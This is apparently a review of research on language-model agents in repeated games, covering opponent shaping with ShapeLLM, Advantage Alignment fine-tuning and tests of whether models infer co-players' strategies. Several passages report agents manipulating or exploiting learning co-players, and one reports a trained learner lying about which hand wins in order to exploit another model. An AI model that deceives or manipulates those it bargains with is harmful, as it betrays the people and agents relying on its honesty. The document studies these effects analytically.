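An online summary of the conference version of Garcia Segura and colleagues' paper describes two further tests. In one, shaping in the dilemma failed when the prompt no longer included the record of earlier episodes. In the other, it worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. If the memory result holds, slow updates alone were not enough for shaping in the dilemma. Both results are weak evidence because the summary is a secondary source and gives no figures for either test.

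### Different starting policies and prompts

The letters used to label the moves affect how a model plays before any training. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to create learners with different starting policies. They measured the model's choices for all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked pairs that made it cooperate roughly 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. They then trained a new shaper against each learner, and every shaper exploited its learner almost completely.

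The learners have a tendency that helps a shaper but doesn't show in these averages. In the table below, "after exploitation" means after a round in which the learner cooperated and the shaper defected. This assumes that each recorded pair of moves lists the learner's first, as the game's prompts do. The fourth column gives the calculated payoff that a player who always defects would earn from each learner over a long game, before any training.

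| Approximate starting cooperation | Cooperates after exploitation | Cooperates after mutual defection | Constant defector's score before training | Trained shaper, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 3.58 | 3.99, 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 3.57 | 3.95, 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 2.47 | 3.98, 0.07 |

The last learner cooperates with a constant defector in a share y of rounds, where y = 0.75y + 0.24(1 − y), so y = 0.49. The defector then earns 1 + 3 × 0.49, or 2.47 points a round. Even the least cooperative learner was therefore quite easy to exploit, and a constant defector would have earned most of the final score against the other two before any shaping. A model that began with tit-for-tat might be much harder to exploit.

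There is good evidence that the shapers influenced what their co-players learned, rather than only exploiting a generous starting policy. The final scores imply that all three learners ended up cooperating in at least 98% of rounds, against a shaper that hardly ever cooperated. Training made these learners more cooperative, whereas it taught the two naive learners in the baseline to defect. The training curves also showed shapers cooperating for longer with the learners that started out less cooperative.

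Changing the prompt had more effect. When the payoffs appeared in a table instead of a sentence, the shaper scored 3.50 in the dilemma and its co-player scored 0.53. The researchers suspect that the new format changed the shaper's own starting behaviour, since other shapers had done well against learners with varied starting policies. Results in matching pennies and chicken barely changed.

When the moves were listed in the opposite order, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and mutual cooperation made up 99% of opening play in the dilemma. In some runs, neither policy changed because the models so rarely tried anything else. To counter this, the researchers added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choices, and gradually reduced it to zero. The shaper then reached 3.99 in the dilemma. In chicken, one run in five still got stuck with both players swerving,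 which lowered the shaper's average to 2.77.

### Below the safe payoff

The headline score of 3.96 is too high for a co-player that looks after its own interests. Let x be the share of rounds in which the shaper cooperates and y the share in which the learner does. Each act of cooperation lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the averages are

shaper's score = 1 − x + 3y

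learner's score = 1 − y + 3x.

The learner can always get at least 1 by defecting. For it to score at least that much when it cooperates, y can be no larger than 3x, which means the shaper must cooperate at least a third as often as the learner does. The shaper therefore does best when the learner always cooperates and the shaper cooperates one time in three, which gives the shaper a score of 1 − 1/3 + 3, or 3.67.

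The same limit applies to extortion. Putting the reported scores into the two formulas gives x ≈ 0.03 and y ≈ 0.998, which means the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the learner in more than 99%. The learner could have scored ten times as much by always defecting.

The shaper's retaliation doesn't explain the learner's cooperation either. A defection gains the learner 1 point immediately. Since the shaper cooperates in only 3% of rounds, its response can lower the learner's score by at most about 0.1 points in each later round. Even if one defection made the shaper stop cooperating for the rest of a twenty-round game, the learner would lose only about 0.9 points on average. Defecting once would still raise the learner's total score, and defecting in every round would raise it much more.

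A likely explanation is that the learner had stopped exploring. This is an inference from the published settings, and Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test it. PPO learns only from moves the model makes. At a cooperation rate of 99.75%, only about one in four batches of 100 rounds contains a defection, and the others provide no evidence of what defecting would earn. Those other batches also give no signal against cooperating, because PPO compares the result of each move with the learner's expected score. Once that expected score is about 0.1 points a round, earning 0.1 points is no worse than expected.

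The learner learns little from its rare defections. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the average update towards the better of two moves is proportional to the product of their probabilities. That product is 0.25 when the learner chooses both moves equally often, but about 0.0025 here. The shaper could therefore have made cooperation worthwhile until the learner almost never defected, then withdrawn its own cooperation slowly enough that the learner did not return to defecting. This would fit the three phases of training.

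The reversed prompt supports this account, since the researchers saw nearly deterministic policies fail to change under it even though defecting would have earned more reward. The matching pennies results also support it. A learner that loses 99.5% of rounds would gain 2 points in almost any round by switching its choice, but the final policies did not switch.

The penalty for drifting from the original model counts against it, because that penalty should pull a learner back towards its starting policy, and the least cooperative learner defected often at the start. But the penalty may have been too weak to matter, or the learner may have been recovering too slowly for the experiment to show it. The researchers tested frozen copies of the players after 200 to 300 training epochs, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the learner would have escaped with more training.

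A simple test of this explanation would be to make the learner defect in a random 5% of rounds, which would give it about five examples of defection in every batch. If lost exploration is the cause, the learner should rediscover defection and again score at least 1 point a round, and the shaper's score should fall to 3.67 or less. Another test would be to keep training the learner against the frozen shaper. Shaping would remain possible whatever the result, but these tests would help distinguish influencing a learner that can still learn from exploiting one that has stopped.

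### One learner at a time

It also matters whether the shaper learned a reusable skill. If it met a fresh learner in every trial, it would have to practise the whole process of teaching a beginner and then exploiting it. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe setting the players' policies at the start of training and mention no reset between trials. The results fit a single continuous run, since five small updates are unlikely to have turned a learner that cooperated 25% of the time into one that almost always did.

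If there was no reset, the two models changed together over hundreds of trials. The shaper's reward covered one trial at a time, so the shaper got no direct credit for a sacrifice that brought gains many trials later. In that case, some of the steering may have come from the gradual change in the shaper's own weights, and a frozen copy of the final shaper might not be able to repeat it. That copy cooperated in only 3% of rounds with its trained partner. Unless it behaved very differently when the counts showed an unfamiliar co-player, it would give a new learner little reason to cooperate.

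The experiments do not show whether a trained shaper can steer an unfamiliar learner, because the researchers tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained with. The runs with different starting policies and prompts show that the training procedure works on several kinds of learner, but each run used a newly trained shaper. A direct test would be to freeze a trained shaper, pair it with an unfamiliar learner and track both players' scores as the learner updates. The pairs scored almost the same over 50 and 100 rounds as over 20, but their weights were frozen throughout, so these longer games do not test whether the shaper can steer a learner's updates.

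The researchers also tuned each shaper's learning rate, clipping range and weight on value prediction to the game and the co-player. They kept the naive learner's settings the same in every game except matching pennies. In the dilemma, the shaper's clipping range was 0.2 against the most cooperative learner and 0.0001 against the least cooperative one. With the default settings, results had varied widely from run to run.

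Some of this tuning addressed a problem with the shaper's value head, which has to predict the total from 100 rounds near the start of a trial and the points from a single round near the end. Because the head starts out random, its errors were large enough to swamp the part of the update that improves the shaper's moves. Some agents even learned to make illegal moves, apparently because the penalties made their future scores easier to predict. An attacker facing an unknown co-player would have to find workable settings without many practice runs against it, so the reported scores are closer to what shaping can achieve under good conditions than on a first attempt.

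Garcia Segura and colleagues list their use of one small model as a limitation, and leave open whether larger models would be better shapers or harder to shape. They also point out that games with two players and two moves have unusually clear incentives, and that single-token moves prevent the models from signalling, negotiating or making promises. Conversation could help a shaper by letting it explain what it will reward. It could also help the co-player, which might work out from a written account of the game that defecting guarantees it a point a round, instead of learning this by trial and error.

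## Can fine-tuning produce agents that reciprocate without being exploited?

Fine-tuning can produce agents that reciprocate without being exploited in most runs, at least in short two-player games. Piche and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct model with a training rule called Advantage Alignment. In about three-quarters of runs, the agent cooperated with a copy of itself and stopped cooperating with defectors. ShapeLLM's shaper learned whatever raised its own score, which in the prisoner's dilemma left its partner with almost nothing. Advantage Alignment also serves the agent's own score, but it trains the agent to act so that the other player benefits from cooperating too.

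### One extra term

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed the rule for small neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a move in round t with the agent's own advantage, aₜ. Advantage Alignment credits it with

aₜ + βγ × bₜ × (γaₜ₋₁ + γ²aₜ₋₂ + …)

where bₜ is the co-player's advantage in the same round. The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, so it measures how well the game has been going for the agent. Multiplying it by bₜ gives a positive number if the agent has done well and the round is good for the co-player, or if the agent has done badly and the round is bad for the co-player. The discount factor γ is the one used for later rewards, and β sets how much the extra term counts.

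For example, suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.4 for the agent and +0.8 for the co-player. Ordinary training would discourage cooperation because it uses only the −0.4. If the agent's advantages in the last two rounds were +1 and then +0.5, the sum in brackets is 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.26. The extra term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.26, or about 0.91, and the total is about +0.51, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the two past advantages were −1 and −0.5, the extra term is about −0.91 and the total about −1.31, so training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

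The next table adds the credit for defecting, assuming its advantages have the opposite signs (+0.4 for the agent and −0.8 for the co-player).

| Agent's last two advantages | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +0.5 | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| No earlier rounds | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| −1, −0.5 | −1.31 | +1.31 |

The top and bottom rows push the agent towards tit-for-tat. In the first round there are no earlier rounds to add up, so the extra term is zero and the opening move gets credit only for what it earns the agent. The agent therefore learns to open with cooperation only once its co-player has begun to reward cooperation.

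Duque and colleagues derived the term by assuming that the co-player's probability of choosing a move grows exponentially with the move's expected return. The agent can influence these choices because its later behaviour affects the co-player's returns. Suppose the co-player shares fairly in round 3 and the agent gains from this. If the agent is generous in rounds 4 and 5, sharing in round 3 becomes more valuable to the co-player, which will then share more often. This is why the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the co-player's present one.

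Unlike LOLA, the method needs no second derivatives. Training took about as long with the extra term as without it. Runs ranged from 6 hours on one high-end graphics card for the dilemma to 48 hours for Trust-and-Split.

The sum of an agent's past advantages doesn't show which player was responsible for them. This matters little in a two-player game, since only one co-player could have helped or harmed the agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds one such term for each co-player. Every term uses the same sum, so an agent that one player has treated badly gets credit for hurting every co-player. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) proposes a different method and considers only two-player games, because a defection then has only one possible source.

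### Adapting the rule to language models

One of the two main changes Piche and colleagues made was to how they estimated advantages. Duque and colleagues had trained a value function for each player, but value functions have often been unstable or ineffective in language-model training. Piche and colleagues instead used the shared-seed baseline from their ordinary GRPO runs, and calculated it for both players because the formula needs both advantages.

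The shared seeds should matter more here than in ordinary training. When two agents in Trust-and-Split share by value, the one with the winning hand gets 100 points and the other gets 0. If the baseline were an average over all deals, an agent that had just held two winning hands would appear to be doing well, and the extra term would credit it for generosity even if its co-player had been greedy. When every game in the group deals the same hands, the luck cancels out and the remaining differences reflect how the agents played.

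The baseline estimates each round's advantage from everything the agent earned from that round to the end of the game, so the "past" advantages in the formula also include present and future rewards. Their sum is therefore a noisy measure of how the agent had fared up to that point.

The other change was a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, meant to stop it from learning a strategy that works only against its latest self. In each training game, the agent played against its current self with probability one half and otherwise against a version from the buffer. Storing many versions takes little space because each is only a LoRA adapter.

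Piche and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered, and trained each resulting setup three times. The table shows the average points per round when the trained agents played themselves, with the spread across runs. The last two rows are reference values.

| Setup | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
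| Without the buffer | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both players fully cooperative | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both players greedy | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the alignment term, the score in the dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, the score for mutual defection. Agents trained without it became greedy in every run of all three games, even though these runs still used the buffer.

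In Split No-Comm, the agents cooperated when trained with the buffer and were greedy without it. In Trust-and-Split, they did as well without the buffer and their results varied less, though three runs are too few to conclude that the buffer did harm. Piche and colleagues found that learning stalled in Trust-and-Split without the shared-seed baseline, which they attribute to the noise that private hands and free conversation add to the scores. The baseline made little difference in Split No-Comm, where both agents' items have the same total value in each round, so luck doesn't favor one agent over the other. In the dilemma, the method is the same with or without the baseline because nothing is dealt at random.

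Piche and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the weight β, and for each game chose the smallest that reliably kept agents from learning to be greedy. That was 0.5 for the dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, the agent learns much as it would under ordinary GRPO. If β is too large, the extra term can reward agents for harming both themselves and their co-player, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

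A suitable β also depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles the agent's own advantage but quadruples the extra term, which is a product of two advantages. Piche and colleagues divided rewards by a fixed number in each game to keep them in a similar range, but a developer with a new game would still have to search for a suitable β.

### Against copies, cooperators and defectors

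For the main comparison, Piche and colleagues trained eight agents in each game and had them play 256 games in each pairing. In the dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round by cooperating and then defected. Over ten rounds, an agent that does this averages 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have averaged by defecting throughout. The defector averages 1.4, less than half of the 3 points it could have earned by cooperating.

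The other two games allowed more partial cooperation. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and defector were again fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, where players have to talk, the cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors were models trained with ordinary GRPO. The scores are averages per round.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Split No-Comm** | | |
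| Advantage Alignment, its copy | 109.8 ± 17.5 | 109.8 ± 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134 ± 5.3 | 102.7 ± 19.4 |
| Advantage Alignment, defector | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 86.5 ± 1.9 |
| Cooperator, defector | 68.3 ± 0.0 | 141.7 ± 0.0 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | | |
| Advantage Alignment, its copy | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, defector | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
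| Cooperator, defector | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |

The agents lost only slightly to defectors. In Split No-Comm, where two greedy players would get 82.5 points each, the Advantage Alignment agent scored half a point a round less than that against a defector, while an unconditional cooperator scored 14 points less. In Trust-and-Split, the agent scored 1.3 points less against a defector than two greedy players would against each other.

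Its scores with copies of itself are harder to interpret because the averages combine two kinds of outcome. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored exactly what greedy players score, the other six averaged about 119 out of 127.5 in Split No-Comm and about 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split, so the large spreads come mostly from the failed runs. In the dilemma, one of the eight runs was unstable.

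The failed runs also help explain why the agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploitative in both games. In Split No-Comm, cooperators got 102.7 points, compared with the 127.5 they would have got from a fully cooperative partner. Two runs that bid for everything could account for more than half of that loss. The successful agents must still have taken some advantage, probably because they had little reason to hold back against a co-player that never retaliates and, having trained only against versions of themselves, may rarely have met one.

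In Trust-and-Split, the six successful agents may hardly have exploited cooperators. If the two failed agents treated cooperators roughly as the ordinary GRPO agents did, the six successful agents and their cooperative partners each averaged about 43 points. Full sharing would have earned each side 50, so the shortfall looks more like imperfect cooperation than successful exploitation.

It is not fully clear why some runs failed. Piche and colleagues report that, in these runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its words during play eventually stopped matching those the training software calculated. The updates became unreliable, the language drifted, and the model often failed to follow the answer format. But the agents may have become greedy first, because training can't correct them once both always bid the maximum. Every game from the same seed then has the same score, so both players'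 advantages are zero and so is the extra term. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term leaves any Nash equilibrium unchanged, including mutual defection. A developer can at least detect a failed run easily, from the agent's low score against its own copy, and discard it.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could produce the same behaviour without fine-tuning. They told the model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation and defection meant in each game. In Trust-and-Split, for example, cooperating meant being honest about the hand, then bidding 10 with the winning hand and 0 with the losing one. The prompted model played something like tit-for-tat in the dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the other two games. The prompt gave the model the strategy, so its difficulty was in carrying it out. This is a limitation of a 2024 model with seven billion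 parameters, and a stronger model might follow the same instructions without fine-tuning.

The tests of cooperation also paired each agent only with its own copy, never with an Advantage Alignment agent from another run. Copies have the same habits, so they could agree on how to open, how to phrase an honest message and when to forgive, but agents trained separately might not. If an agent mistook an unfamiliar partner's cautious opening for defection, it could start a cycle of retaliation that it would never enter with its copy.

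### A new learner meets a frozen agent

Fixed defectors are a weak test of whether an agent can be exploited, because a learning opponent can search for weaknesses that a fixed program would miss. Piche and colleagues therefore froze Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary GRPO to train new models against them, leaving the new models free to earn points in any way they could. Across eight runs, the new models learned to cooperate with the frozen agents rather than exploit them.

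In a comparison run, the same kind of learner played Trust-and-Split with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The learner began exploiting GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating which hand wins, as another learner had done with GPT-5 nano. In one such conversation, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained arithmetic but nothing about whether its partner might be lying.

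The two results don't settle whether larger models are harder to exploit. The Advantage Alignment agents were trained against competitive players, while GPT-OSS-120B had no such training and used little reasoning effort. A fairer comparison would give the large model more reasoning effort and tell it to check its partner's claims.

The learner's incentives explain why it cooperated with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. Against these agents, a greedy player earned 86.5 points a round in Split No-Comm and 30 in Trust-and-Split. A copy that cooperated earned 109.8 and 41.6, even with the failed runs included. Ordinary GRPO credits a move with what happens later in the same game, so this difference can affect what the learner learns. GRPO also assumes that the co-player is fixed, which is correct here because the other agent's weights are frozen.

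Piche and colleagues call cooperation the learned best response to their agents. It can't quite be the mathematical best response in a ten-round game, because a player still gains by defecting in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gains 2 points against tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy bid with a losing hand in the last round gains only 5 points in a game worth about 500, so a learner could easily miss it. With longer training, the learner might start defecting in the last round, and a frozen agent could not prevent it.

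### The co-player's rewards

One objection to the method is that training requires the co-player's advantages. The agent can't calculate the extra term without knowing how well each round went for the other side, and two companies whose agents negotiate would not normally share this information. Piche and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the agent needs it only during training. The trained agent is an ordinary language model that reads its own observations and sees none of its co-player's private information or rewards.

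That reply is convincing for an agent that a developer trains in simulation and then freezes, because the developer wrote the game and owns both players, and so knows all the rewards. But it does not cover an agent that keeps learning from real negotiations, or one whose simulated partners have rewards that differ from what its real partners value. If the developer has misjudged what a supplier values, the agent may learn to "reward" the supplier with concessions that are worth nothing to the supplier.

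The extra information might also have unfairly helped Advantage Alignment in the comparison with ordinary GRPO. Duque and colleagues had this worry about their own experiments, so they made both players' values public in their bargaining game. In Trust-and-Split, the hands are private until after the bids, and only Advantage Alignment and the agents trained on summed rewards used the other player's rewards in training. Greedy agents heavily exploited the summed-reward agents, so the information alone does not produce an agent that protects itself.

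*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* addresses the objection more directly by studying how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and lead a defector to cooperate. The agent models how its co-player responds to its moves. It doesn't need the co-player's rewards to do this because it can observe the responses directly.

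### Trials instead of a guarantee

The other objection is that, although Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy players and new learners, a different co-player might still find a weakness. They reply that an analytic worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define when the players' interests are partly shared. In a zero-sum game, a player's worst case is an opponent that does everything it can to lower the player's score. In a bargaining game, such an opponent would also hurt itself, and it is unclear how much a developer should worry about such a partner.

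For the prisoner's dilemma, though, a useful guarantee can be defined. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who follows tit-for-tat exactly never finishes more than 5 points behind its co-player, however long the game is and whatever the co-player does. A developer could check how close a trained agent comes to this. In a ten-round game, an agent could face about 350,000 different histories when choosing a move, which is a manageable number of prompts for a seven-billion-parameter model. From the agent's probability of cooperating after each one, the developer could calculate which co-player would gain the most at its expense. The result would hold only for the prompt wording tested, and Piche and colleagues found that their models' behaviour could change with the answer format they requested.

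No such check is possible in Trust-and-Split, because a co-player can write anything in its messages. The new learner explored some of the possible messages by trial and error and found no exploit, but this shows only that one seven-billion-parameter model failed in eight repeats of a training run of limited length. A stronger model that plans its lies might succeed. The evidence for robustness is therefore better in games with few moves than in conversation, where deployed language models would need it most.

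### Does the finished agent shape learners?

The finished agent influences learners, but probably only in the way any reciprocal player does. It rewards cooperation and punishes greed within a game, which can shift a learner's weight updates towards cooperation. The sample games fit this account. In one game of Split No-Comm, the co-player defected in round 2, and the agent defected in rounds 3 and 4 before returning to cooperation. The agent's weights were fixed, so it was adapting in context to the co-player's recent moves.

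An Advantage Alignment agent can't respond to its co-player's learning because its record of play covers only one game of ten rounds. It can't tell whether a greedy opening comes from a new learner, an experienced defector or a learner that is gradually improving, so it would treat them all alike if their moves so far were the same. SHAPER and ShapeLLM's shaper, by contrast, had a memory of the whole trial.

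There is a stronger case for calling the training process shaping. The formula assumes that the co-player will adapt when the agent changes what the co-player's moves are worth, and Duque and colleagues argue that a return-maximising co-player must do so after each of the agent's updates. In Piche and colleagues' runs, however, the learning co-player was the agent itself, and in about half the games the co-player was a stored version that was not learning. The runs therefore don't show an agent influencing an independent learner while both update.

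To measure how much of the effect on learners is due to reciprocity, a researcher could train one group of new learners in the dilemma against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent and another against hand-written tit-for-tat. If both groups learned to cooperate equally fast, Advantage Alignment would be best understood as a way to find reciprocal strategies in games where they are hard to write by hand. Trust-and-Split is such a game, since the untrained model could not follow even a detailed description of tit-for-tat there.

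A fixed reciprocal policy protects the learner playing against it from a kind of exploitation that is possible with a shaper that keeps changing. A frozen agent that reciprocates responds to a cooperative partner the same way in every game, so it can't teach a learner to cooperate and then gradually stop cooperating itself, as ShapeLLM's shaper did.

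## Do language models recognise whom they are playing, and adjust?

Language models adjust to simple, visible patterns in a co-player's moves, but in most of the available tests they are much worse at working out how a co-player reasons or learns. This gap is possible because recognising a co-player involves four separate abilities: predicting the co-player's next move, inferring the strategy behind it, choosing the best reply, and anticipating how the model's own move will change what the co-player does later.

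A short game against tit-for-tat shows how these can come apart.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | D | D | ? |
| Co-player | C | C | C | D | ? |

The co-player will defect in round 5 because the model defected in round 4, but the model can predict this without knowing the co-player's strategy. A grim trigger player, which defects forever after the first betrayal, would have produced the same record and would also defect next. Even the crude rule that the co-player will repeat its last move gives the right prediction.

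With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to a defection within that round is to defect, which scores 1 point instead of 0. A model that defects in every round will keep predicting its co-player's moves correctly and score 10 points over the next ten rounds. If it cooperates instead, it loses a point in round 5, but tit-for-tat returns to cooperation in round 6, and the model scores 27 points over the ten rounds. To see this, the model has to anticipate its own influence on the co-player. It also has to infer the co-player's strategy, since grim trigger would keep defecting even if the model cooperated.

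### Predicting the next move

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses co-players whose next move has a known probability, so that forecasts can be scored exactly. The game is 50 rounds of matching pennies, here called hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point from the hider if their actions match and loses one if they differ.

Some co-players are simple programs, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats a move that won and changes one that lost. Others learn, and they differ in how deeply they reason about the model. ToM0 (for "theory of mind", the ability to reason about other minds) estimates how often the model picks each action. ToM1 treats the model as a learner like ToM0 and works out what the model expects. ToM2 allows that the model may be reasoning about a learner, as ToM1 does.

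Xie and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded games, so its forecasts could not affect play. The model's typical error was 41 percentage points before fine-tuning and 36 after fine-tuning on examples of good moves, although the same kind of fine-tuning had clearly improved its play. Always answering 50% gave a typical error of about 23 points (all three figures are square roots of the published mean squared errors). Some of the model's error may be overconfidence, because the researchers took its forecasts from the probabilities it gave to the answers "0" and "1". The test covered only six games of ten rounds.

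Training directly on the co-player's true probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt named the co-player's type and settings. The typical error fell from 28 points to 10. The model had learned to combine this description with the record of play, and on a fresh set of games its error rose from 11 points to 23 when it had only the record. When half the training examples omitted the description, the error on games without one was 18 points, compared with 22 for a model whose examples all included it. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, the simplest learner.

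OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort, had a similar difficulty. Given the learner's exact update rules, it calculated nearly all the probabilities correctly. When it was given neither the rules nor the co-player's identity, its typical error was about 25 points. GPT-5.4 could therefore do the arithmetic but could not tell which learner it faced.

### Inferring the strategy

A fixed co-player is easier to identify than a learner. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) told models that their co-player was one of two types, each of which chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities. In one example, the first type plays action A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each time the co-player plays A, the odds that it is the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each time it plays B, they should fall by roughly half.

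The researchers measured what the models had inferred by asking them for an answer in words and by training linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. For the larger models, accuracy was above 75% when each type had one strategy, compared with 50% for guessing. It dropped below 65% when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds.

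Across the study's games, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden quantities. But a probe might find information that the model never uses, or it might do the inference itself. To test the second possibility, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history. It almost matched the probe at estimating how often the co-player chose each action, but did no better than chance at identifying the co-player's type, so the model must have done some of the inference about type.

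The models also became worse at revising their estimates as a game went on. By round 10, the correlation between the changes in their internal estimates and the changes that probability theory requires had fallen below half its initial value, and the later changes were also too small. This matters little against a co-player that never changes strategy, but it could make a model slow to notice one that switches mid-game.

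Reasoning before answering helps. Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini, which could not, the verbal questions. Like the open models, GPT-5.4 mini did worse on the version with red and blue rounds. The two reasoning models did better on that version, perhaps because its two pairs of strategies gave them more chances to tell the types apart. Their estimates still drifted over time, but more slowly.

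That success did not extend to co-players that learn. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to estimate what its co-player expected it to do next, an expectation that depends on the model's own moves. Its estimates were typically off by 16 points, while giving the same answer every time would have been off by 11. Asking for this estimate first did not reliably improve the model's forecast.

### Choosing the best reply

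A model can contain enough information about its co-player to choose well and still choose badly. Sobotka and colleagues had the three open models play games with two actions, random payoffs and a co-player that chose at random with fixed probabilities. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its internal estimate of the co-player's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B earned only about a third of the extra payoff that perfect play would earn over random choice. One cause was a bias towards the action labelled "A", which persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the actions.

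The prompt may explain a little of the shortfall, because it warned that players might adapt. This co-player never did, but a model that took the warning seriously might reasonably have hedged. GPT-5.4 mini mostly avoided the problem. Following its own stated estimate would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief about its co-player when they supplied one. It chose the better action in 36 of 54 decisions when it used its own estimate of what the co-player expected, and in 52 when it was given the true value. The true value almost gives the answer away, because a seeker that expects the model to choose 1 will usually choose 1 itself. The difference between 36 and 52 is therefore a measure of how much GPT-5.4 failed to infer.

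In a group game, the best reply also depends on the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute an equal share of the target, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 units when p is 0.1 and only 4 when p is 0.9. A group should therefore contribute nothing at low risk and reach the target at high risk.

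When six copies of one model played together, four of the five production models tested paid close to an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked which plan earned more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly changed. Qwen-2.5-7B had shown a related gap in Piche and colleagues' bargaining games, where it could not carry out tit-for-tat even with instructions.

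The models responded more to their partners. In another part of the study, one model joined five scripted players that always paid 0 or always paid 4. In both cases the model's best reply is to pay nothing, though it can't be sure of this at first because the partners might change. After about six rounds, the pool has either reached the target or can no longer reach it, so any further payment is wasted. The table shows the average number of units paid before and after that point.

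| Model | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Three models almost completely stopped paying once payment was pointless. The other two, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, did not. They ran without a reasoning mode, and the game never displayed the running total, so they may have lost track of it rather than ignored it.

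For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in payments across games with fixed partners, and risk for at most 5%. For a perfect player, risk would have accounted for half. "Without adaptation" is therefore too strong a description of how these models treated their partners, though it fits their response to risk. None of them consistently found the best reply. They played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those the best plan was to pay an equal share, which they usually did anyway.

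### Anticipating one's own influence

Most of these experiments cannot test whether a model anticipates its own influence, because nothing the model does changes how its co-players behave. Sobotka and colleagues' co-players acted with fixed probabilities. Huynh and colleagues included partners that copied the group's average payment, but one player could not change what they paid. If four players pay 2 units and the model pays nothing, the average is 1.6, and the partners still pay 2, the nearest permitted amount.

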